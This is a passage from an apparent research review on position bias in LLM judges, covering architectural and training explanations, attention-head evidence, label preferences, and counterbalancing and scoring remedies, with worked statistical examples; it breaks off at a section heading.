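Chowdhury measured each input token's influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by calculating how much a small change to that token would alter the last token's final vector. With prompts of 2,048 tokens, the positions ranked by influence almost exactly as the formula predicts (a correlation of 0.99). This is good evidence that some positions have more influence than others before a model has learned anything.

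Training raised the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest across prompt positions from about 100 to about 1,000. It also spread the last token's advantage over the final 10–15% of the prompt and added spikes where one document ended and another began. A second answer near the end of a prompt could therefore gain influence from training.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested a similar theory on ten trained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They measured the attention share at each layer instead of assuming one value of α. They then compared the predicted and measured influence profiles, using a distance that is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they place all the influence at opposite ends. Over 30 combinations of models and texts, the average distance was 0.09 for predictions using the measured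 shares, compared with 0.60 for a fixed share of one half and 0.62 for attention alone. When they strengthened or weakened attention inside six of the models, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

Chowdhury objects that these attention shares come from trained models, so the good fit cannot show that architecture alone produces the profile. The objection is fair, but Chowdhury's own measurements on untrained models largely answer it by showing that the profile exists before training. The two studies make a stronger case together, because the other shows that a similar theory describes large trained models.

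Herasimchyk and colleagues identify signals about token position as another force, which favours recent tokens when it lowers the attention given to distant ones. Wu and colleagues calculated how this competes with the mask. If attention shrinks by a factor of e^(−m) for each token of distance, influence in a model with t layers is greatest at a distance of about

t / (e^m − 1)

With 24 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 230 tokens before the end. If each answer is 300 tokens long and the closing instructions are short, the peak falls in the second answer. With m = 0.01, the peak would be about 2,400 tokens back, before the prompt begins, so the first answer would have more influence than the second. This calculation leaves out residual connections, but it shows that the architecture can favour either slot.

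None of these profiles measures how well a model performs a task. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval for future work, and Chowdhury acknowledges that influence does not directly measure retrieval accuracy. Decoders generally have both a causal mask and residual connections, yet several newer models tested by Zhang, Huang and colleagues solved problems placed in the middle of a long text almost as well as those at the end. A model can therefore still use the middle of a text even when low baseline influence makes that harder.

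### What a model learns from its task

A model might also favour certain positions because its training rewarded doing so. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* by training models from scratch on two memory tasks, with no human text. They used the architectures of OpenAI's GPT-2, in two sizes, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Each model made 25 passes through 100,000 lists of 64 nouns.

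In free recall, every position mattered equally. In running span, the model had to report only the last one to seven words, depending on a cue. If each number is equally likely, the last word is needed every time and the seventh from the end only one time in seven.

| Training | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect recall, usually starting with the first word and moving forwards |
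| Running span | Better recall of the latest words |
| Both tasks, GPT-2 | U-shaped accuracy when recalling the whole list |
| Both tasks, Llama | Near-perfect accuracy, with recall starting at either end |

These results support the view that training produces the recency effect, since the effect appeared when the task rewarded attention to recent words. The tendency to start with the first word needs a further explanation, because free recall gave no extra reward for that word. Salvatore and colleagues suspected that left-to-right processing was the cause, and they trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward, recalled the first words best and usually began with them. T5, whose encoder lets every word draw on every other, recalled words about equally well at every position and was equally likely to begin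 with any of them. This difference fits their explanation, although T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its attention mask.

They also tested whether attention sinks support recall of early words. They disrupted attention throughout every layer in which the first token received more than 0.8 of the attention weight, averaged over the tokens that could attend to it. In free recall, accuracy fell across the list, and most for the first item. Accuracy on the running span task hardly changed. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks no longer showed a U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama's accuracy fell only near the beginning.

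Disrupting attention to other positions damaged recall only locally, so the first token seems to have a special role. But the main intervention affected whole layers, which may have other functions that free recall needs. Attention sinks are not necessary for a primacy effect, because the recurrent network showed one without sinks.

Training on simple recall may not resemble training on ordinary text. For a closer match, Salvatore and colleagues gave the models part of a list of symbols and had them fill in what came next. The U-shape appeared again when the missing symbols came sometimes from anywhere in the list and sometimes mostly from near its end, though it was much smaller in Llama.

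Wu and colleagues found further evidence that training data play a role. They studied small attention networks that matched an item to one of eight labelled examples. When the right example was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured earlier examples more. A U-shape appeared only when the training data were biased towards both the first and last examples. The U-shape Chowdhury found before training does not contradict this, because Chowdhury measured influence and Wu and colleagues measured accuracy.

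### How training could bias a grader

These experiments concern retrieval, but a similar process could affect judging. Suppose a developer trains a grader on pairs in which the better answer comes first 60% of the time. The grader can improve its accuracy by starting with odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the first answer. It will then choose the second answer only if the content favours that answer by more than 1.5 to 1. If the grader always gives its most likely verdict, it will choose the first answer in every pair where it can't tell which answer is better, even though the first answer was better in only 60% of the training pairs.

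A small imbalance in training could therefore produce a large bias on close pairs and almost none on easy ones. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that the bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. But there is no direct evidence that the training data of popular judges has such an imbalance, and developers rarely publish enough about that data to check.

### Is the bias mathematically unavoidable?

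Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, conclude that a causal mask makes "primacy bias" inevitable. In their first theorem, they prove only that, for at least one list, reversing the order changes the probability of at least one output. They define any such change as primacy bias, so their definition would also cover a judge that always chose the last candidate.

The theorem also assumes that the model's output depends on the position of tokens as well as their content. The proof shows that a model unaffected by reversals would violate this assumption, so the result comes mostly from the assumption and little from the causal mask. A masked model still has no built-in guarantee of treating two orders alike, but the theorem gives no minimum size for the difference, so it is compatible with the nearly even preferences of the best judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested.

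The argument that early items have an advantage rests on positional privilege, the total attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens. With four tokens, one layer and equal attention, the totals are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. But the model produces its verdict from the last token, which gives all four the same weight. The proof that positional privilege always decreases from the start of the prompt to the end omits a term that is zero only when two positions receive equal attention from later tokens. A trained model can attend more to a later answer, so the proof does not cover trained models.

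*Bias by Necessity* also reports two experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the first, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and saw a misleading number (the anchor) either before or after some background information. The distance between the estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor, averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came later. A lower figure means a stronger pull, so early anchors had more effect.

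The reported effect size is 0.52 standard deviations, within the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but the published means and standard deviations imply about 0.79, outside that range. The prediction was also not a strong test. The part of the formula that comes from language models and working memory gives only 0.05, and the researchers had to multiply it by a constant of roughly 7 to 11, taken from earlier studies of anchoring, to reach the predicted range.

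In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while holding either a two-digit or a six-digit number in mind. The longer number increased the advantage of early anchors, and people with better working memory showed a smaller position effect. Limited memory therefore seems to matter in people, but this does little to explain why a model with both answers in its prompt would prefer one of them. The tasks also differ, because shifting an estimate towards a number is not the same as choosing the best candidate.

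Another theorem shows that removing order effects by averaging over every order of n candidates takes n! runs of the judge, which is 120 runs for five candidates and about 3.6 million for ten. Pairwise grading needs only two runs, so averaging over every order is practical there. If the judge uses k random orders instead, the typical error is at most 0.5/√k, so 2,500 runs would bring it down to 0.01 or less. The theorem doesn't apply to graders that score each candidate separately.

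### Influence is not preference

None of the architectural theories explains why an answer with more influence should win. Chowdhury's measure is the size of a change in the model's final vector, so it doesn't show whether the change helps or hurts the answer. If the first answer has more influence, its strengths count for more, but so do its mistakes.

On this view, the architecture could lead a model to give more weight to the first option. That extra weight would make it choose the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. But to predict a verdict, we would still have to know what quality the model treats as average.

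The theory is hard to refute because it leaves the judges' standards free to vary. Mikhailov and colleagues' judges favoured the first answer more on relevance than on naturalness. A fixed weight on the first answer could explain this difference if the answers were further above the judges' standard for relevance than for naturalness, whereas a fixed bonus for the first slot could not easily explain it. Researchers would have to measure those standards separately before the difference could count for or against the theory.

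In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared an original machine-learning paper with a copy containing a planted flaw. Even when a judge chose the original in both orders, the order often changed the length of its reasoning and the confidence it reported.

The researchers also examined cases in which a judge chose the original in only one order. When the judge was right, the more capable models' explanations identified the flaw at least 86% of the time. The figure was 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the clearest position biases. So most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses based on position. Order seems to have affected either whether the judge found the flaw or how much weight it gave the flaw. Researchers could distinguish between these by checking whether the explanations in the other order also mentioned the flaw.

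### Evidence from inside the judges

Researchers can test causes more directly by changing a judge's internal processing and checking whether its position bias shrinks. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) did this with 41 open-weight judges, ranking attention heads by their role in position bias and disabling the top ones. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

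This is the strongest direct evidence on the mechanism, and it fits training better than architecture alone. The causal mask applies to every head in an ordinary decoder, so if the mask alone produced the bias, the effect should be spread over many heads, and disabling random ones should have made more difference. A small group of heads with a large effect looks more like something the judges learned. But around half of the bias remained, and that part could come from the architecture. The random heads may also be a weak comparison, because some of them may do very little.

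Mukherjee and Sitaram also found evidence that judges can get a comparison wrong without losing the relevant information. On a benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 judges, averaged over both answer orders, matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%. It still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of features such as length and position, whereas a control with shuffled labels reached 50.7%.

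If forgetting caused the mistakes, this information should have been missing, so the result is evidence against poor memory as a general explanation of bad verdicts. It is less direct evidence about position bias, because averaging both orders had already cancelled much of that bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram also acknowledge that a classifier can find information in a judge that the judge did not use.

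A judge's activations contain some sign of whether its verdict will change before the answers are swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained classifiers on four judges' activations from a single order. The classifiers predicted which verdicts would change in the other order better than a method that used the judge's choice and other information from outside the activations. The judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs with stable verdicts but only 47% to 51% of the pairs whose verdicts changed. The classifiers may therefore be detecting uncertainty about close or difficult pairs, which would explain when position matters but not why a judge favors one slot.

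There are few other direct tests. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) could increase or reduce seven kinds of bias by shifting a judge's activations, but position bias was not one of them.

### A learned preference for "A"

An apparent preference for the first answer may be a preference for its label. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes bias towards a position from bias towards a token such as "A", which may be more common than "D" in the model's training text.

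The preferred letter differs between models. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that wrote multiple-choice questions and found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B. Most of the models underused D. When the researchers removed the letters, the models shifted towards the first position, so the letters had been masking part of a preference for putting the correct answer first. The results show that letter and position preferences can differ, but not how large either is in a grader, because these models were writing questions rather than judging answers.

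In a pairwise test, researchers can separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A by also reversing the labels. Suppose a judge chooses the first of two equally good answers 70% of the time when it is labelled A, but 40% of the time when it is labelled B. The logarithms of the odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Half their sum, 0.22, measures the position preference, and half their difference, 0.63, measures the label preference, so the label accounts for most of this judge's apparent position bias. Alone, the position preference would make the judge choose the first answer 55% of the time, and the label preference would make it choose A 65% of the time.

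Changing the answers' labels changed which slot Claude-v1 favoured, which we would not predict from either the causal mask or a memory of the answers' content. *SCOPE* (2025) describes a method, PriDe, that estimates a model's preference for each option label from 5% of the data, so researchers can measure that preference before attributing a bias to position.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts on the main findings about models. "Memory" means that an answer does better or worse because the model retrieves it more or less easily.

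| Finding | Memory | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order changes verdicts on two short answers | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Judges favour different slots | Not explained | Possible if their designs differ | Possible if their training differs |
| GPT-4o-mini favours different slots on different tasks | Not explained | Possible if quality or prompt layout differs | Possible |
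| The first of two good options wins, but the second of two poor ones | Opposite expected if early items fade | Expected if the first has more influence | No clear prediction |
| New labels change the favoured slot | Not explained | Not explained | Expected if the model has learned to prefer a label |
| A few attention heads carry much of the bias | No clear prediction | Not expected from the mask alone | Expected if the bias is learned |
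| Summaries neglect the middle of a text | Expected | Possible in trained models | Expected if both ends were more useful in training |

Training explains the most findings, but partly because it is the least specific explanation. Almost any preference could come from some set of training data. The architectural explanation makes firmer predictions about how much influence each position in the input has, and better measurements support it, but it needs extra assumptions to predict a grader's verdict. The memory explanation fits summaries of long texts better than comparisons of two answers.

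Architecture limits what a model can learn from training, so the two are not entirely separate explanations. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data that favoured the first and last positions equally. Networks given explicit information about position learned to favour both, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour the first but not the last.

Some of the comparison with human memory may also hold at a more general level. Early tokens feed into every later token, much as people have more chances to rehearse the first words of a list. Salvatore and colleagues argue that models and people both adapt to situations where recent information is especially useful. These similarities could explain why the recall curves look alike even though the mechanisms differ.

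The accounts do differ on what would happen if developers changed the training data but kept the architecture. Researchers could train three copies of the same grader on the same pairs, with the better answer usually first, usually second, or equally often in each slot. If training causes most of the bias, the first two graders should favour opposite slots and the third should favour neither. If the architecture causes most of it, all three should favour the same slot. Testing each grader with both sets of labels, on good and poor answers, would also show whether it had learned to prefer a letter and whether extra influence helped an answer or exposed its faults.

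## How far does changing the order of presentation solve the problem?

Changing the order of presentation largely solves the problem when researchers average many verdicts, for example to compare two systems. It is less reliable for a single decision, because a strong position bias can make the verdicts from the two orders contradict each other, which leaves only a tie.

### A method from experimental psychology

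Swapping two answers is a simple form of counterbalancing, which psychologists use to stop the order of items or tasks from distorting their results. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used it with human participants. The study divided 60 reasoning problems into four sets and matched the sets to four tasks in four different ways. Each participant got one of the four versions at random, so nobody saw the same problem in two tasks. Half of the participants solved problems before grading solutions, and the other half graded first.

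People remember a list they have already judged, so researchers often give different orders to different people, and the order effects cancel only in the group average. A language model can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so the same model can judge the same pair in both orders. Counterbalancing can therefore correct a single verdict from a model, which is rarely possible with a person.

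### Combining two verdicts

The strictest rule gives a system a win only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and counts every disagreement between the orders as a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) applied this rule to 500 comparisons between two systems that write empathetic replies, which took 1,000 calls to the judge.

Developers who can see the probabilities behind a verdict can also take the probability that answer X wins in each order and average the two. Or they can average the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that X wins) and convert the result back into a probability.

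Suppose the log-odds for X would be 0.4 without position bias, and the first slot adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever answer is in it.

| | Log-odds for X | Probability that X wins |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| X second | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Average of the two probabilities | – | 0.58 |
| Average of the two log-odds | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| No position bias | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Averaging the log-odds recovers the true preference exactly, because the first-slot bonus cancels, as in *BayesJudge*. Averaging the probabilities slightly understates the preference, because equal steps in log-odds change a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1. If the first slot added 3.0 instead of 1.0, the average probability would be only 0.52. Both averages always give the same winner, so the difference matters only when the strength of the preference is used, for example as a reward.

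Many judges return only a verdict. If this judge always gave its most likely verdict, it would choose whichever answer came first, and the strict rule would record a tie. If it instead chose at random according to its probabilities, it would choose X in both orders 28% of the time and Y in both orders 13% of the time, and its two verdicts would disagree 59% of the time. Counting each disagreement as half a win for X gives 0.58 again. Discarding the disagreements would give X 69% of the remaining wins, which exaggerates its advantage.

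Averaging the two orders cancels the first-slot bonus only if the bonus is the same whichever answer comes first, though it can differ from pair to pair. Suppose the grader prefers X by 0.4 in log-odds, and the first slot adds 1.0 for X but 2.0 for Y, perhaps because Y opens with its best point. The log-odds for X are then 1.4 when X comes first and −1.6 when Y does, and their average of −0.1 favours Y. No rule for combining these two measurements can recover the 0.4, because they depend on three unknowns, the preference and the two bonuses.

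Averaging over both orders still corrects some complicated biases. For example, if a grader gives the first answer's merits and faults a weight of 1.2 and the second's a weight of 1, each answer has an average weight of 1.1 over the two orders, so the better one still wins.

### Orders for longer lists

Reversing a list of five candidates leaves the middle one where it was, so longer lists need more than a swap. A Latin square is a set of orders in which every candidate appears once in every slot. The simplest way to make one is rotation, which moves the first candidate to the end and repeats. A Williams square also balances which candidate comes directly after which. These are the orders for four candidates:

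| Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|
| A B C D | A B D C |
| B C D A | B C A D |
| C D A B | C D B A |
| D A B C | D A C B |

In the rotation, B comes directly after A three times, and no other candidate does. If A is so poor that the next answer looks good beside it, only B benefits. In the Williams square, B, C and D each directly follow A once.

AI judges react to the previous candidate. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, using 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66.6% of proposals when it had just accepted one and 73.0% when it had just rejected one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency. The human raters of Chinese exam essays showed the opposite tendency, giving higher marks after a run of high marks.

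With an odd number of candidates, a Williams design needs twice as many orders as there are candidates. The table compares the methods for a list of five.

| Method | Orders | What cancels | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | Any number | Nothing exactly | Part of every order effect, less with more orders |
| Rotation | 5 | Preferences for slots | Effects of which candidates come before which |
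| Williams design | 10 | Preferences for slots, effects of direct neighbours, and effects of which of two candidates comes first | More complex effects, such as the influence of the candidate two places back |
| All permutations | 120 | Every effect of order | Biases unrelated to order |

Averaging results across presentation orders cancels position bias exactly only if the bias is additive on the scale the developer averages. If the bias is additive in log-odds but the developer averages probabilities, it may not cancel fully.

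The error of random ordering follows a simple formula. If a list has N possible orders and the judge reads m different ones chosen at random, the average keeps this share of the variance caused by order:

(N − m) / (m(N − 1))

Five candidates can be presented in 120 orders. Reading five of those orders leaves 19% of the variance, reading ten leaves 9%, and reading 20 leaves 4%. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls to 44%, 30% and 20% of its original size. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many orders.

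In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) ran five judges on all 24 orders of four answers to measure how much of the variance across orders remains under the balanced designs. Four random orders would leave 21.7% of it. Rotation left 6.0% to 10.8%, depending on the judge, and the Williams square left 3.3% to 7.7%.

Rotation cannot remove what Yuan and Yuan call a precedence cycle, in which A does better when it comes before B, B when it comes before C, and C when it comes before A. Rotating A B C gives B C A and C A B, which keep the same circular order, so the cycle affects all three equally. Cancelling it requires a reversed order such as C B A. Developers who test a judge with the same rotations will also miss the problem, because a cycle doesn't make the rotated verdicts differ. However, Yuan and Yuan could not confirm that cycles were why rotation sometimes did worse than other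 designs.

### Measured gains and costs

Presenting the answers in more orders improved the accuracy of all five judges, but the weaker ones gained far more. Each judge had to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge | One order | A list and its reverse | Four orders, rotation | Four orders, Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.9% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |
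| Gemma-4-31B | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 55.1% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 58.4% | 61.9% | 62.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.8% | 47.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Most of the gain came from using several orders rather than from how those orders were chosen. The Williams square beat rotation by at most 1.1 percentage points in these tests. Its average lead on six-option multiple-choice questions was 0.7 points, which did not meet the standard of evidence Yuan and Yuan had set in advance.

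Li and Ding found a similarly small advantage when they simulated judges choosing the best of six items. The Williams square beat random orders by 1.2 to 3.1 points for a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, which treated the first slot differently from the rest, but made no detectable difference for one modelled on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With an even number of candidates, though, it needs no more orders than rotation, so there is little reason not to use it. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), for example, used a Williams square to present ten therapeutic frameworks to language models in ten orders, with three runs of each.

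A few random orders can be enough. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffling the marks in a scoring prompt into three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave, and random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Agreement with people improved mainly for strongly biased judges.

The benefit of swapping pairs varies more. Averaging over both orders raised the mean accuracy of Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges from 57.7% to 62.5%. Soumik tested the strict rule with five judges, and the results depended on the benchmark.

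| Judge | Change in agreement with people on MT-Bench | Change on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 points | −6.5 points |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 points | −11.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 points | −4.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 points | −7.5 points |

In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Soumik concludes that swapping the order harms judges' performance on such pairs and advises against it. But much of the loss probably comes from the scoring. When a judge's verdict reverses, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single verdict in a random order would be right half the time. The strict rule scores the reversal as a tie, which is always wrong because every LLMBar pair has a winner. If GPT-4o reversed about 22% of its verdicts, this alone would lower its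 accuracy by 11 percentage points. In that case, swapping would have revealed the judge's unreliability without making its judgement worse.

Swapping doubles the number of calls, but it can still cost less than using a stronger judge. In Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the highest agreement, 71.0% on MT-Bench, by reading both orders with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring guide. It cost about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method for about $0.015.

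The extra calls may also do little to improve agreement with human scores. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) turned thousands of pairwise comparisons of student essays into a score for each essay. Reversing the order changed 10% to 51% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the set of essays. Yet the strict rule changed agreement with human scores by only −0.006 to +0.026, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B, on the set of essays where it reversed half of its verdicts.

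### Do ties hide a strong bias?

Averaging can make a strongly biased judge look neutral. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options each and swapped the options' labels in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with each labelling, so each option won half of the time.

The strict rule has the same weakness, which can affect many pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order changed 25% of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% from a small Qwen model and 76% from Llama 3 8B. In the newer *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, eight judges changed 31% of their verdicts on average, and the most consistent judge changed 24%.

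Order matters most for close pairs, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that people disagree about those pairs too, so a tie may be the right result. But the worked example would also end in a tie, even though its true preference is 60%.

It works better to average the judge's probabilities across the two orders before choosing a verdict. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which explained its reasoning and then chose either answer or a tie. When they combined the finished verdicts, accuracy was 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench, with ties counted as half right. When they averaged the probabilities first and then picked the most likely verdict, accuracy rose to 73.1% and 78.1%. The judge often chose a different answer after the swap, but it was usually more confident when it chose the better one.

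If the probabilities are unavailable, developers can estimate them by running each order many times. In the worked example, X would win about 16 of 20 runs when it came first and about 7 of 20 when it came second. As in Yin and colleagues' test at temperature 1, the randomness reveals the hidden preference, but the estimated log-odds would have a standard error of 0.37, almost as large as the true value of 0.4. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 270 runs in each order.

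Running the judge more times does not help if it always gives the same letter, as Claude Opus 4.8 did. Won and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of items on which a model mostly gives the same letter under both labellings. They estimate that an indifferent model would do this on about 34% of items by chance. Opus did so on 61% of items through Anthropic's command-line tool. With reasoning enabled, Opus did so on 22%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share fell from 100% to 22%.

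Reasoning can also make hidden preferences harder to recover. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning pushes a judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1. When GPT-4o compared pairs on RewardBench, the average spread of its probabilities was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. A judge that reasons may therefore contradict itself less often, but when it does, its probabilities may reveal little about which answer it prefers.

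### When random order is enough

A random order for each question is usually enough to compare two systems over many questions. Suppose that the systems are equally good, and that the judge picks the same answer in both orders on 70% of pairs and a different one on the rest. With 1,000 calls, a researcher can test 1,000 questions once each or 500 questions in both orders. Either method gives each system half of the wins on average. The typical error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 1.9 points with 500, so new questions are more useful than swaps. If the judge's verdicts don't vary between identical runs, swapping is the better use of calls only when it reverses more than half of the verdicts.

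Judging each pair in both orders is still worthwhile when questions are scarce or when researchers want to know how often the verdict depends on order. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports pairs with unstable verdicts separately, because an average would hide them. It also treats each pair as one observation, because counting the two orders as independent would make the sample look twice as large as it is.

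Even with random order, researchers can draw the wrong conclusion if they average on the wrong scale. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects items one at a time. Group A has two items with log-odds of acceptance of 1.5 and −2.5, and both items in group B have log-odds of −0.5. The average log-odds are the same, but the judge accepts 45% of group A and 38% of group B. Li and Ding simulated a larger version, with 15 items per group and much more variation in one group than the other. Simple averaging wrongly found a significant difference in 18% of simulations with 30 random orders and 55% with 150, when a sound test would do so in about 5%. A statistical model that worked in log-odds avoided most of these errors. They are errors, though, only if quality is defined as average log-odds. Someone who wants to know which group the judge accepts more often should compare the acceptance rates.

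Randomizing the order is not enough for a single decision, such as marking one student's essay or keeping one answer in best-of-N selection. The judge's bias may average out over thousands of students, but it can still lower the mark of a student whose essay was shown second. With two candidates, the developer should run both orders and send the pair to a person or a stronger judge if the results disagree.

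With more candidates, some decisions still depend on which balanced set of orders is used. Yuan and Yuan averaged over six orders of six-option questions, then repeated the process from a different starting order. For each of their two strongest models, the final answer changed on about 14% of questions with rotation and 9% to 10% with Williams squares.

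## Can the grader itself be changed so that order stops mattering?

Yes, but only two kinds of change guarantee that order has no effect. A developer can score each candidate in a separate prompt, or alter the model's attention so that the order of the candidates doesn't affect the result. Training reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it, and changes to the prompt have mixed results. A grader unaffected by order can still be wrong, so each remedy also has to preserve accuracy.

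Several studies measure both-order accuracy, the share of pairs for which a judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that guessed at random would score about 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt included this instruction, yet GPT-4 still reversed 35% of its verdicts on very similar answers. The instruction may have reduced the bias, but it didn't eliminate it.

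The judge can also reason before giving its verdict. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's ordinary Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its larger model R1. The table shows both-order accuracy on JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, maths and coding, and on FollowBenchEval, which tests whether answers obey several constraints at once.

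| Model size and benchmark | Ordinary Llama | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, JudgeBench | 32.3% | 30.5% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 48.6% | 46.0% |
| 8B, FollowBenchEval | 30.2% | 40.9% |
| 70B, FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 54.6% |

The losses on JudgeBench could be due to chance, because the test has only 350 pairs. The largest gain was on constraints, perhaps because a judge can check a word limit in one answer without looking at the other.

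Long reasoning also makes a grader slower. When Xu and colleagues timed several reward models on 100 prompts, RRM-7B, which reasons at length, took 203 seconds. Their own model, Rubric-ARM, took 34 seconds and was far less sensitive to order.

The judges in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) use written criteria, as Rubric-ARM does, but they compare images and need no extra training. A model first receives pairs of images with the preferred one marked, and writes criteria that would explain each preference. A second call checks whether the criteria lead to the right choice, and the model rewrites those that fail. It then merges the criteria into one list, which goes into every judging prompt. As few as 100 pairs are enough to build the list, and each comparison still takes one call.

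The table shows how much the judges' accuracy differed between the two orders, in percentage points. In the last column, the model was also given examples of human preferences, with reasons, when it wrote the criteria.

| Judge | No criteria | Generated criteria | Criteria based on human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.6 | 31.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 | 32.6 | 28.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 27.8 | 8.9 |

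Generated criteria alone helped only a little. The human examples helped a lot, but they also raised GPT-5's average accuracy from 72.4% to 88.8%. They came from the benchmark's own training data, so they may have taught the judges what its raters like. Order matters less when a judge can tell the candidates apart, so the gap may have shrunk more for that reason than because the judges used explicit criteria.

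### Scoring each candidate separately

Judging each candidate in a separate prompt rules out any effect of their order, but it also prevents the judge from comparing them directly, which made Ulusan and colleagues' judges less accurate on formal proofs.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on the same pairs of answers. One kind compared both answers in a single prompt. The other scored each answer from 0 to 10 and was rewarded when its two scores ranked the pair correctly, so training needed no human scores. In the table, the "half credit" columns give half a point for a tie, or for a pair that the judge gets right in only one order.

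| Judge and benchmark | Both-order accuracy, comparing | Both-order accuracy, separate scores | Half credit, comparing | Half credit, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 39.1% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 42.0% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude from both-order accuracy that scoring responses separately works better than comparing them. But that measure is stricter for judges that compare. A judge that gave random scores without ties would be right on half of the pairs, while one that picked a winner at random each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter. When being right in only one order earns half credit, neither method has a consistent advantage.

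Direct comparison did better elsewhere. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained a grader that compares two responses directly and a conventional scalar reward model. On pairs similar to the training data, the comparing grader was right 69.5% of the time, averaged over both orders, and the scalar model was right 65.8% of the time. On unfamiliar material, the figures were 74.4% and 70.9%.

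Scoring each answer separately takes far fewer calls when the list is long. Twenty candidates need 20 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 380. Each call is also a little shorter, since the J1 judges wrote 300 to 400 tokens to score one answer and about 500 to compare two.

This remedy works by hiding the other candidates, so its success doesn't test the prediction that scoring each candidate as it is read weakens the order effect. A proper test would keep both answers in one conversation but ask for a score for the first before the second appeared. The song contests suggest that the order effect could survive even then. One version of J1 scored each answer in a single reply, but it had both answers in its prompt before it scored either. Its overall performance was similar to that of the version that gave only a verdict, but overall accuracy doesn't show how much the order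 mattered.

### Rewarding the right verdict in both orders

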